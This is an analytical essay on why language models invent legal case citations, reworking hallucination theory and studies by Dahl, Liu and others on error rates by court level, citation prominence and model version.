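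OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 per 100 questions. A lawyer would presumably want a much higher threshold, given what happened in *Mata*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong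 answer loses nine points.

The incentive to guess doesn't depend on how the model finds its answers, so a model with retrieval still gains from guessing whenever its search fails. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents the argument, again combining next-word prediction with accuracy-based testing.

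According to the theory, models invent answers about obscure cases because the facts appear too rarely to be learned and the scoring rule favours an invented answer over none. Naboulsi points out that the 2025 analysis identifies both causes but does not separate them empirically. Later training could also have the opposite effect. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes models that learn to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong. In such a model, low prominence would predict abstention better than fabrication.

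### An average is not a ranking

Both bounds concern an overall rate. Kalai and Vempala show that one can compute a separate bound for each type of fact, so Supreme Court and district court citations could in principle have different lower bounds. Within a type, the theory does not rank one case above another, and regularity requires that all unseen statements be equally likely to be true.

The proof uses facts that appear once in the training text only to measure how much that text left out, and the false output comes from the missing part. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a model gets the facts appearing once wrong, and Kalai and Vempala's memorising algorithm reproduces all of them correctly.

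Ranking individual cases by risk requires the further assumption that a model recalls a fact more reliably the more often its training text repeats it. Badhe and colleagues give a reason to believe this. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little after each batch of text, and the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact gets few, noisy adjustments, which later text can overwrite. They report that performance falls nonlinearly as facts become rarer. The assumption is about how today's models learn and does not follow from either theorem.

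The average also depends on how the questions are chosen. The theorem with prompts assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training data mention them, so most questions would be about well-known cases. A researcher who samples cases at random will ask about obscure ones far more often.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and Vempala themselves object that references usually recur. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear exactly once, so the bound does not force a model to invent references.

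Case law probably has the same property. Suppose a model's training text contained each opinion in Adusumilli and colleagues' federal network once, with its own citation at the top. Those citations and the ones between opinions add up to about 12.8 million mentions. An uncited opinion would be mentioned only once, and at most 1.3 million opinions could be uncited, so the once-mentioned share cannot exceed about 10%. If only the roughly 300,000 opinions with no links in either direction were uncited, the share would be 2.3%. The true share for this network is between these two figures, so the theory's floor for federal case citations looks low. But those isolated opinions are 23% of the network, so sampling cases at random would select one about ten times as often as sampling mentions.

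A model's error rate can be high even when the theorem's floor is low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store references alongside other information. Two or three mentions may not be enough for a model to learn a page number. If so, the extra assumption about repetition, not the theorem, explains the errors that matter most in law, and the theorem supports a link with in-degree less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

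The theory applies to calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration isn't essential. This matters because further training disturbs calibration in the chatbots that lawyers use. Under the same assumptions about sparsity and the equal likelihood of unseen facts, any model that sometimes produces statements absent from its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate, and nearly all of those new statements will be false. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrates it on a few, which it has no basis for choosing correctly.

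The theory explains fabricated reporter citations better than misstated holdings. A combination of name, volume and page that has never appeared before is almost certainly wrong, but a sentence about a holding can be new and still follow from the opinion.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) challenge the equal-likelihood assumption. In science, some unseen statements are more plausible than others, and under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever make a discovery. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that the models made more correct discoveries when the training data contained more facts that appeared only once. They instead assume a band of promising candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should make about one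 discovery for every hallucination within the band. Legal rules probably have such a band, although page numbers do not. A model trained on many decisions on a subject could correctly guess how a court ruled in a case outside its training data.

Competition from more common associations may also predict errors better than rarity does. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description with one decisive fact. Across eight model configurations, the error rate in one version of the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The researchers suggest that a more frequent association overrides the right one. If this also happens with legal citations, a moderately cited case would be risky when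 it shares a party's name with a famous one, and a rarely cited case with a distinctive name would be somewhat safer than its citation count suggests.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, and trained them on film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay far below the share of once-seen facts without breaking the bound. The relationship between these three quantities varied so much across models and data that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide rather than an equation.

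In a small transformer (the type of network behind modern chatbots) trained on invented biographies, deliberately showing 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model probably produced more of the facts it had learned well, rather than learning the rare facts any better. A legal model could similarly lower its overall hallucination rate by citing landmark cases more often, without becoming more reliable on obscure ones.

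### In-degree as a stand-in for training frequency

The theory papers do not discuss citation networks, and apparently no one has published a measurement of how closely a case's in-degree follows its frequency in a model's training text. It is reasonable to infer that the two are related, because court opinions are public, free archives publish them in bulk, and each opinion that cites a case repeats the case's name and reporter citation. To rank cases, in-degree only needs to put them in roughly the right order.

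The inference is stronger for some details than for others. An opinion that cites *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), a case on when a defence lawyer's mistakes justify a new trial, repeats the case's name, reporter citation, court and year. It may also state the holding, but it will rarely mention who wrote *Strickland* or how the case reached the Supreme Court, so those details may appear only in *Strickland* itself and in writing about it.

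| Detail | Repeated by citing opinions? | Could a model get it right without recall? | Expected link between in-degree and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and reporter citation | Nearly always | Hardly ever | Strong |
| Court and year | Nearly always | Often, from the reporter and volume | Moderate |
| Holding | Sometimes | Sometimes, from similar cases | Moderate |
| Author | Rarely | Sometimes, if the court is small | Weak |
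| Procedural history | Rarely | Sometimes, since few outcomes are possible | Weak |

Researchers can test these expectations by comparing how well in-degree predicts errors about a case's author and errors about its reporter citation. If it predicts both equally well, repetition by citing opinions cannot be the main cause. General fame would be a better explanation, because famous cases attract commentary that names the judge.

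In-degree is also an imperfect count of mentions because it counts a citing opinion once, even if that opinion refers to the case twenty times. Later references usually take a short form such as "466 U.S. at 687", which repeats the volume but gives a different page. A heavily cited case therefore appears with many page numbers that a model could give instead of the case's first page.

In-degree can fail as a proxy for how often a case appears in text, because sources other than court opinions also discuss cases. News coverage made *Mata* famous within weeks, before courts had much chance to cite it. Many American law students read about *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York dispute over a fox, in their first-year textbooks, but judges have much less reason to cite it. Models should be less likely to invent facts about these two cases than their in-degree implies.

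Several websites may carry the same opinion, which multiplies its mentions without adding citations, but developers try to remove duplicates from training text. Deleting extra copies of an opinion does not remove other opinions' citations to it, so deduplication should bring training frequency closer to in-degree.

Paywalls have the opposite effect. A citation helps a model only if the citing opinion is in its training text, and many district court rulings are easy to find only in commercial databases. The problem is worse for decisions that lawyers cite by Westlaw number. If no other opinion cites such a decision, it has an in-degree of zero, like an uncited decision in the *Federal Reporter*, but its number may appear nowhere on the open web and might never have been in the training text. Citations made after a model's training ends cause a similar error for recent cases, because they raise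 the in-degree without adding to the training text. A researcher can fix that by counting only citations made before the cutoff.

Repetition can also teach a model something false. Both proofs assume error-free training text, but Castel's opinion in *Mata* and the press coverage of it printed the name of a fake case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, many times. If repetition aids recall, later models should reproduce that name more easily than the names of most real decisions. Whether they also reproduce the fact that the case is fake depends on how often the surrounding text mentions it.

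## Questioning models about known federal cases

If citation counts roughly reflect how often cases appear in the training text, models should make fewer errors about heavily cited cases. Only one large study appears to have compared errors with a case's position in the citation network. In it, Dahl and colleagues asked four language models (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) more than 800,000 questions about federal cases. All four models date from 2023 and were replaced long ago, so their error rates are out of date, but the differences between kinds of case may have persisted in newer models.

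### The sample and the questions

The researchers balanced their 5,000 Supreme Court cases by year, their 5,000 court of appeals cases by circuit and year, and their 5,000 district court cases by state and year. A Wyoming decision from 1950 was therefore far more likely to be selected than a New York decision from 2010. They drew only on the *U.S. Reports*, the *Federal Reporter* and the *Federal Supplement*, which leaves out most unpublished decisions and therefore the most obscure cases. The Supreme Court cases go back to 1794, the court of appeals cases to 1895 and the district court cases only to 1932.

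The researchers could check answers to nine of the fourteen tasks against existing databases. Four of the nine require basic information about a case: whether it exists, which court decided it, its reporter citation and who wrote the opinion. Four more require knowledge of the opinion or its later history: whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a word-for-word quotation, a case that the opinion cites, and the year the Supreme Court overruled it. In the last, the model must say whether two given cases agree. Some tasks make sense only for certain courts, so only six of the nine cover all three levels of court.

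The other five tasks ask about a case's facts, its procedural history before and after the decision, its core legal question, and its central holding. No database lists the right answers, so the researchers looked for self-contradiction, using 100 cases per level. They put each question to a model twice, with a setting that makes the answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers conflicted. When asked for the holding of *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance*, a model first described a rule about what an insurer owes for a lost ship, then a rule about when a foreign insurer may sue in federal court, so at least one answer must be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

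This method gives only a lower bound, because a model can make the same mistake twice. To measure how much it misses, Liu and colleagues later selected 300 of the answers about central holdings, one for each case, with a preference for answers that had passed the contradiction test. They checked all 300 in Westlaw and found only 42 were right, so at least 73 of the 115 answers that had passed the test were wrong.

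For the nine tasks with known answers, Dahl and colleagues asked each model every question twice, once on its own and once after three worked examples. The main results come from the version with examples. They did not count abstentions as errors, reasoning that a model that declines to answer has not hallucinated. This seems fair, but it greatly affects the results by court.

### What the 58% averages

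On the tasks with known answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's rate as 69%. PaLM 2's rate was between those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

These figures average very different tasks. GPT-4's error rate was 0% for naming the court that issued a Supreme Court decision and 96% for naming the author of a court of appeals opinion. A plain average of its rates across all tasks and court levels is 58%, the same as the published figure, or 54% without the worked examples. A different selection of questions would have produced a different average, so 58% is not the chance that a chatbot's answer to a legal question is false. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, still cites it as the rate for general-purpose models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) attributes the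 range to the specific models tested and adds that models have improved greatly since.

A case's prominence can also make little difference on some tasks. When models were asked whether a court affirmed or reversed, or whether two cases agree, most error rates were close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The lowest was GPT-4's 40% on the outcomes of Supreme Court cases, without examples. When asked for a verbatim quotation, GPT-4 produced a correct one for about 0.2% of Supreme Court cases without examples and for practically none with them. That rate is so low, even for landmark opinions quoted on many websites, that the matching procedure may be partly responsible.

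The question about the year of overruling covered the 279 Supreme Court cases that the Court has explicitly overruled. GPT-4 got 73% of the years wrong when given examples, and the other models got between 87% and 98% wrong. When asked about central holdings, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 60% of the Supreme Court cases, 83% of the court of appeals cases and 77% of the district court cases. With 100 cases at each level, the standard error is about four or five percentage points, so the sample is too small to show whether the court of appeals and district court rates differ.

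### Errors by court level

Across all the tasks with known answers combined, every model did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on courts of appeals cases and worst on district court cases. Dahl and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on the local law that most litigants need. The pattern is less consistent on individual tasks. The table shows GPT-4's results, with three examples in the prompt, on the six tasks that cover all three court levels. Abstentions make up the remainder.

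| Task | Wrong: Supreme Court | Wrong: appeals | Wrong: district | Right: Supreme Court | Right: appeals | Right: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 18% | 13% | 5% | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Court | 0% | 49% | 83% | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Reporter citation | 69% | 47% | 27% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Author | 80% | 96% | 92% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Quotation | 85% | 64% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
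| A case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% | 17% | 4% | 7% |

Errors rise at each step down from the Supreme Court to the appeals courts to the district courts only on the question about the court. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4's error rate goes from 56% to 61% to 62%. Without the court question, it goes from 67% to 63% to 58%, the reverse of the published pattern. The other three models still do better on Supreme Court cases without that question, but their error rates no longer rise between the appeals and district courts. GPT-3.5's averages, for example, are 68%, 78% and 77%.

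When a model is asked which court decided a case, the prompt includes the reporter citation, which reveals the court's level and so narrows the answer to the Supreme Court, 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts. A model that uses this information and otherwise guesses at random will be right 100%, 8% and 1% of the time, respectively. Dahl and colleagues point out that this makes the task harder for lower courts, but they include it in the pooled comparison without correcting for the difference. In a six-task average, this question alone would produce a gap of about 16 points between the Supreme Court and the district courts, even for a model with no information about any of the cases beyond the court's level.

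A simple correction separates knowledge from luck. Suppose a model knows the court for a share *k* of the cases and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

For GPT-4 on the courts of appeals, *a* is 0.51 and *g* is 1/13, so *k* is about 47%. For the district courts, *a* is 0.17 and *g* is 1/94, so *k* is about 16%. For the Supreme Court, the formula gives 0/0 because guessing alone would score 100%, so GPT-4's perfect score is not evidence of knowledge. The drop from the courts of appeals to the district courts remains after the correction.

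Even 47% and 16% are probably too high as measures of recall, because a model can make an informed guess. A state agency among the parties reveals the state, and a date before 1981 rules out the Eleventh Circuit, which did not yet exist. (The published table also gives GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identical error rates for district courts on this question, to three decimal places, both with and without examples. One model's results may have ended up in both columns.)

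Guessing complicates the author question too. The Supreme Court has had nine seats for most of its history, so a model that can work out from the date who was sitting will name the right author about 11% of the time if it picks at random, and more often if it picks a justice who wrote many opinions. Llama 2 scored 12%, and GPT-4 did only a little better, at 20%. Llama 2 also named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, a nineteenth-century justice known more for dissents than for majority opinions.

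GPT-4 did slightly better on district courts than on courts of appeals when asked about a case's author and about a case it cited. This may be because the district sample, unlike the appeals sample, has no cases from before 1932. A model can also earn credit on the cited-case question by naming a case that district courts cite often, such as *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, which would be a sensible guess for almost any recent ruling on summary judgment.

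### Abstention on obscure cases

GPT-4's error rate on reporter citations fell from 69% for Supreme Court cases to 27% for the more obscure district court cases, but only because it abstained more often. It abstained on 18% of Supreme Court cases, 53% of courts of appeals cases and 73% of district court cases. When it did give a citation, it was wrong 84% of the time for the Supreme Court, 99% for the courts of appeals and more than 99% for the district courts.

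As Dahl and colleagues report, abstentions were generally rare and had no substantive effect on the findings, but this task and quotation were exceptions. When asked without examples for a quotation from a court of appeals or district court opinion, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost always declined, and their hallucination rates were close to zero. Providing three examples was meant to bring out what the models knew, but here it mainly led them to guess. GPT-3.5 stopped declining and was wrong every time, while GPT-4's error rate rose to 64% for appeals courts and 74% for district courts.

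GPT-4's behaviour on reporter citations fits the pattern in Badhe and colleagues' survey, where low prominence predicts abstention better than it predicts fabrication. Anyone predicting errors from a case's position therefore has to choose whether to predict correct answers or false ones. The share of correct answers falls steeply from higher to lower courts, while the share of false answers can rise or fall depending on how readily a model abstains.

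The share of correct reporter citations drops from 14% for the Supreme Court to almost zero for lower courts, a steeper fall than for authors. This fits the idea that models learn a case's name and citation from the opinions that cite it, but rarely its author. The support is weak because guessing raises the scores for authors but hardly ever produces a correct page number. The citation prompt also gives only the case's name and the level of court. Many lower court cases have common names such as *United States v. Smith*, so some answers marked wrong may be correct citations for a different case with the same name.

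### Real and invented cases

The first task is to say whether a case exists. It uses only real cases, so a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. To check for this, Dahl and colleagues invented citations such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262, and asked the models whether those cases existed. The table shows how often each model accepted real and invented cases when given no examples.

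| Model | Real: Supreme Court | Real: appeals | Real: district | Invented: Supreme Court | Invented: appeals | Invented: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 76% | 83% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 80% | 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% | 98% | 98% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly all the invented cases, and so did PaLM 2 below the Supreme Court. The three models that accepted any invented cases accepted more of them the lower the supposed court. This helps to explain why GPT-4's errors about existence fall rather than rise from the Supreme Court to the district courts in the version with examples. Every case in that test is real, so a model that is more willing to believe in unfamiliar district court cases makes fewer errors on them without knowing more about them.

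The researchers think that GPT-4 and Llama 2 have the opposite bias and tend to deny that any case exists. Llama 2 did reject every real case after the worked examples. The table supports this less well for GPT-4, which accepted about 80% of real cases and almost no invented ones. GPT-4 may have recognised many of the real cases, or it may have rejected the invented ones because the name SolarFlare Technologies sounds made up. A fairer test would pair realistic names with page numbers where no such case begins, which is closer to the errors lawyers have to catch.

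### Circuits and states

Pooled errors were lowest for the Ninth Circuit among the courts of appeals. It covers California and its neighbours. Errors were also low for the Second, Third and First Circuits, all in the Northeast, and tended to be high for circuits in the middle of the country. The comparison covers only cases decided after 1981, because the youngest circuit dates from 1982. Dahl and colleagues link the low errors to the circuits' influence. The Second Circuit hears many of the country's financial cases, the Third includes Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, and the Ninth has the most cases.

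The models did worst on decisions from the District of Columbia Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential court of appeals. The researchers call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. The court's influence on the law may not match how often its opinions appear in text. The two also differ for *Farmer v. Brennan*, which the Supreme Court rarely cites but district courts cite constantly. Much of the D.C. Circuit's work concerns federal agencies, and its authority in that field doesn't necessarily make any single opinion familiar to the models.

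Default guesses may also explain part of the map. When models didn't know which court had decided a case, they tended to name the best-known ones. If a model names the Ninth Circuit whenever it is unsure, it will be right about every Ninth Circuit case it has never seen. Since the court question is one of seven tasks for this level, always answering "Ninth Circuit" would lower that circuit's pooled error rate by about 14 points compared with the others. The paper does not report each circuit's results by task, so readers cannot tell from the map how much of the Ninth Circuit's lead comes from default guesses.

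The same doubt applies to the district courts, which the researchers mapped by state. Models did particularly well on cases from New York, but also on cases from Hawaii and Idaho, which are not centres of American law. Hawaii and Idaho have one district court each, so a model that can infer the state from the parties' names can also name the court. New York has four, but one of them, the Southern District, is famous enough to be a likely default guess.

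### Prominence within the Supreme Court

The researchers measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases by their PageRank percentile, taken from the Caselaw Access Project, a digital archive of American court decisions. They did not do this for lower courts, where most obscure cases are decided, so the study doesn't show whether models invent less about a well-cited district court decision than about an uncited one.

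Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell as PageRank rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they fell gradually over most of the range, then steeply from about the 90th percentile. Dahl and colleagues infer that these models favour the best-known decisions even among Supreme Court cases.

The bend looks like a threshold that separates famous cases from the rest, but the percentile scale would produce one anyway. Suppose citations follow a power law with exponent α. A case at percentile *q*, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, then has a citation count proportional to (1 − *q*)^(−1/(α − 1)). Now suppose that a model's error rate drops by the same amount each time the citation count doubles, with no threshold at all. In terms of percentiles this becomes

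error rate = constant + *c* ln(1 − *q*)

for some positive *c*. From the 50th to the 90th percentile, ln(1 − *q*) falls by 1.6 over 40 points. From the 90th to the 99th it falls by 2.3 over only nine points, so the curve is about six times as steep there. Other heavily skewed distributions have a similar effect, whether or not the power law is exactly right. The published curve is therefore compatible with a smooth relationship between errors and citations, and a plot against the logarithm of the citation count would show whether there is a real break.

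A high PageRank is more useful for identifying cases that a model probably knows than a low PageRank is for ranking the other cases by risk. Cases at the 30th and 60th percentiles both have few citations, and the models did almost equally badly on them. The number of Supreme Court opinions above the 90th percentile depends on which cases are ranked. Based on the size of Fowler and colleagues' network, the top tenth of Supreme Court opinions would be roughly 2,700 cases. Many more would qualify if the ranking covered a whole archive with many lower court decisions.

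Pooling the tasks probably hides some of the effect of prominence. Models make no errors on the court question for Supreme Court cases, famous or not, and correct quotations are so rare that prominence can hardly increase their number. Error rates should fall more steeply with prominence for reporter citations alone.

Llama 2 showed no bend at the 90th percentile. One reason may be that it had learned too little about the famous cases for its errors to fall on them. When given examples, it produced the right reporter citation for only 5% of Supreme Court cases, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5, and it answered that every real case, including landmarks, did not exist.

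### The year of decision

The study also plotted errors against the year of decision, again for the Supreme Court alone. The models did worst on the oldest and the newest cases and best on those from the Warren Court years, 1953 to 1969. (The paper's introduction describes the models as better on newer cases, which is true only up to that point.)

The sample ends in 2015, several years before these models finished training, so training cutoffs don't explain the weak results for recent cases. Very old and very new cases both tend to have few citations. If accuracy depends on how often a case is repeated in the training data, we would expect poor results for both.

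The models' success with Warren Court cases is harder to explain through citations. In Fowler and Jeon's network, citation counts dip for decisions from those years, though the way they built the network may account for part of the dip. The models may do well because the cases are famous. Textbooks, newspapers and encyclopedias discuss Warren Court decisions such as *Gideon v. Wainwright* and *Mapp v. Ohio* at length. If fame is the reason, the number of citations in court opinions predicts errors only because famous cases also tend to be cited often.

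### Questions with a false premise

The researchers also asked models about things that never happened. In one test, they asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge did not write. In another, they asked when the Supreme Court overruled a case that it has never overruled. The cases and judges were real, and a model passed if it did not supply the requested information.

PaLM 2 accepted the false premise at least 98% of the time in both tests, the imaginary dissent and the imaginary overruling. GPT-4 described the imaginary dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of court of appeals cases, about twice as often as GPT-3.5, which did so in 34% and 41%. GPT-3.5 accepted the imaginary overruling more often than GPT-4, at 82% compared with 53%. Llama 2 hardly ever accepted a false premise, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed, which counted as a pass.

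Here too, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse on the less prominent courts, but models can also get famous cases wrong. Dahl and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once invented a dissent by Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, in which she joined the majority. A model trained on thousands of references to *Obergefell* can still answer incorrectly when a question assumes something false, and the case's prominence would not help the user predict that error.

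### One predictor at a time

According to the paper, the researchers designed the sample to support statistical inference about court level, jurisdiction, time and prominence. They published averages for one characteristic at a time. Because they did not estimate the predictors jointly, the study can't show whether PageRank still matters among cases of the same age, or whether court level still matters among cases with the same number of citations. Readers can't make the second comparison from the published results, which report prominence at only one court level.

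Adjusting for age might well strengthen the result for PageRank. Older cases tend to have higher PageRank scores, but the models did badly on the oldest ones. Some high-scoring cases are therefore ones that models get wrong because of their age, which raises the error rate among prominent cases. Comparing cases from the same decade would remove this effect.

Nobody appears to have published such an analysis, though the data are largely public. RegLab, the Stanford lab behind the study, released *legal hallucinations paper data*, which includes sample files with each case's court, circuit, year and the decisions it cites. A researcher could match these cases to a citation network and fit a regression for each task, treating right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as separate outcomes. The 5,000 cases per court level should include enough Supreme Court decisions with few citations and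 lower court decisions with many to distinguish court level from citation count as predictors.

### Newer models

Apparently nobody has published a rerun of the study on models from 2025 or 2026. The *Legal Hallucinations Subset* could supply the questions for one. It contains 5,444 of the original questions from six tasks, with correct answers but no results for any model. Later papers mostly repeat the study's findings. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, restates the patterns by court, circuit, prominence and year without new tests. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) still uses the study as the baseline for how well models recall real federal cases.

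Liu and colleagues have reused some of the data. One of their graphs shows that correct and faulty citations in their benchmark have the same distribution of citation counts, so a model can't pass the benchmark by trusting famous cases. But because they created most of the faulty citations by altering real ones from human-written briefs, the graph doesn't show whether prominence affects which cases models get wrong on their own.

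The closest successor to the overruling task is *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), which tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models on 236 overruled Supreme Court cases. It tests understanding of long texts, so its scores aren't comparable with those from closed-book questions. When asked to verify that one case overruled another, GPT-5 was right 178 times, wrong 55 times and unsure three times. Gemini Pro was right 100 times, wrong five times and answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 was therefore much more accurate, but Gemini Pro does far better under the older study's rule, which counts only false answers. When asked instead whether the earlier case overruled the later one, both models were right every time.

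Demir tested models from 2026 on a related problem. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites a case. The description of that case's holding is blanked out, and the model picks the holding from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". As with the imaginary dissents, many models answered as if the question had a good answer. Six chatbot-style models chose a holding in 38% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o mini, an older model) of these questions. The most cautious system Demir tested, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose one in 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did include the right holding.

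Demir does not break these results down by the cited case's prominence, but the study also tested whether the models recognised cases from memory, for instance by showing them only the citation without the surrounding passage. It found that they know much of the case law. If so, the relationship between prominence and errors has probably changed since the earlier tests. A model that has learned most Supreme Court decisions would make few errors across most of the PageRank range where GPT-4 struggled. Prominence might then matter mainly among the district court and unpublished decisions for which Dahl and colleagues did not measure it.

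## Asking models to supply the authorities themselves

Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they asked models about. Users more often describe a legal problem and ask for cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. The model's errors then depend on which cases it selects as well as on what it has learned. A model that cites only landmark cases might rarely make errors, while one that looks for the closest precedent has to cite obscure decisions and may invent more cases.

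### Drafting court documents

Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts based on real disputes. They collected court filings that contained invented citations and inferred requests that could have produced them. One prompt is a request to draft a plaintiff's objection after a magistrate judge recommended against letting her sue without paying court fees. It includes a description of her finances, a list of her arguments and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

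Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-3.5 and four of GPT-4o. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. Together the models wrote more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document. The researchers checked these in both CourtListener and Westlaw, so they did not have to assume that a case was invented because CourtListener, a free database, lacked it. They mention no web search in this experiment, so the models presumably worked without outside sources.

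GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The paper reports p = 0.001 for the difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o version, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers could identify the best version only after seeing the results. But multiplying p by seven, to allow for seven possible baselines, still gives less than 0.01, so the rise is probably real.

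All 92 prompts come from filings that had already gone wrong, so fabrication is probably less common in ordinary drafting. The prompts may also cover fewer than 92 legal problems, since the two samples in the paper concern the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection, with different finances.

A rate per citation can look reassuringly low to someone who has to file a whole document. If a document has *n* citations and each has an independent probability *r* of being fabricated, then

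P(at least one fabrication) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A document with 11 citations has a 96% chance of containing at least one fabricated citation at GPT-3.5's rate, 13% at GPT-4o's lowest rate and 53% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also write more citations per document, and with 22 citations GPT-5.1's figure would be 78%. These percentages are probably too high, because fabrications are likely to cluster in some documents.

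### Why the model that cites landmarks fabricates more

The experiment also provides some evidence about how the prominence of cases relates to fabrication. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited had a median of more than 500 later citations, while GPT-4o's median was as low as 105. GPT-3.5 thus cited better-known cases than GPT-4o, but it fabricated far more. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the median of 105 and the rate of 1.23% belong to the same version of GPT-4o. They describe GPT-4o's selection as the most diverse, so GPT-5.1 apparently also cited better-known cases than GPT-4o while fabricating more.

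GPT-4o is a later and more capable model than GPT-3.5 and has probably learned more cases at every level of prominence. That would let it cite less famous cases and still get more of them right, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that obscure cases are riskier.

Both patterns can hold at once. In a made-up example, two models each write 1,000 citations, some on legal points that famous cases settle and others on points that only obscure cases address.

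| Legal point | Older model: citations | Older model: fabricated | Newer model: citations | Newer model: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by famous cases | 800 | 120 (15%) | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Addressed only by obscure cases | 200 | 130 (65%) | 600 | 10 (1.7%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both more than three times as likely to fabricate on the obscure points. But GPT-4o fabricates far less overall, even though most of its citations are on those points. Inferring the pattern within each group from a comparison between groups is called the ecological fallacy. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 doesn't show which of GPT-4o's citations to distrust, because that requires comparing GPT-4o's citations with each other.

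### Invented cases have no citation count

The medians also exclude fabrications, which is a problem, because only real cases have citation counts. In the example, the older model writes 80% of its citations on the famous points. Once a researcher removes the fabrications, 680 of the remaining 750 citations, or 91%, are on those points, so the model appears to rely on landmarks more than it did. The newer model's share barely changes because it has so few fabrications to remove.

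GPT-3.5's median probably has the same bias, but its size is limited. Suppose every fabricated citation replaced a case more obscure than the typical real one. Out of 100 citations, the 25 fabricated ones would then rank at the bottom, and the midpoint of all 100 would be the 25th-lowest of the 75 real ones. The corrected median would therefore be the 33rd percentile of the real cases' citation counts. For GPT-4o at its lowest fabrication rate, the same correction moves the median only to the 49th percentile. Citation counts are so skewed that GPT-3.5's 33rd percentile could be well below 500, but the paper reports only the median.

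A researcher studying prominence within one model needs a measure that exists even when the model fails. One option is the prominence of the real decisions on each prompt's legal problem, but Liu and colleagues do not report results by prompt, court, state, year or citation count.

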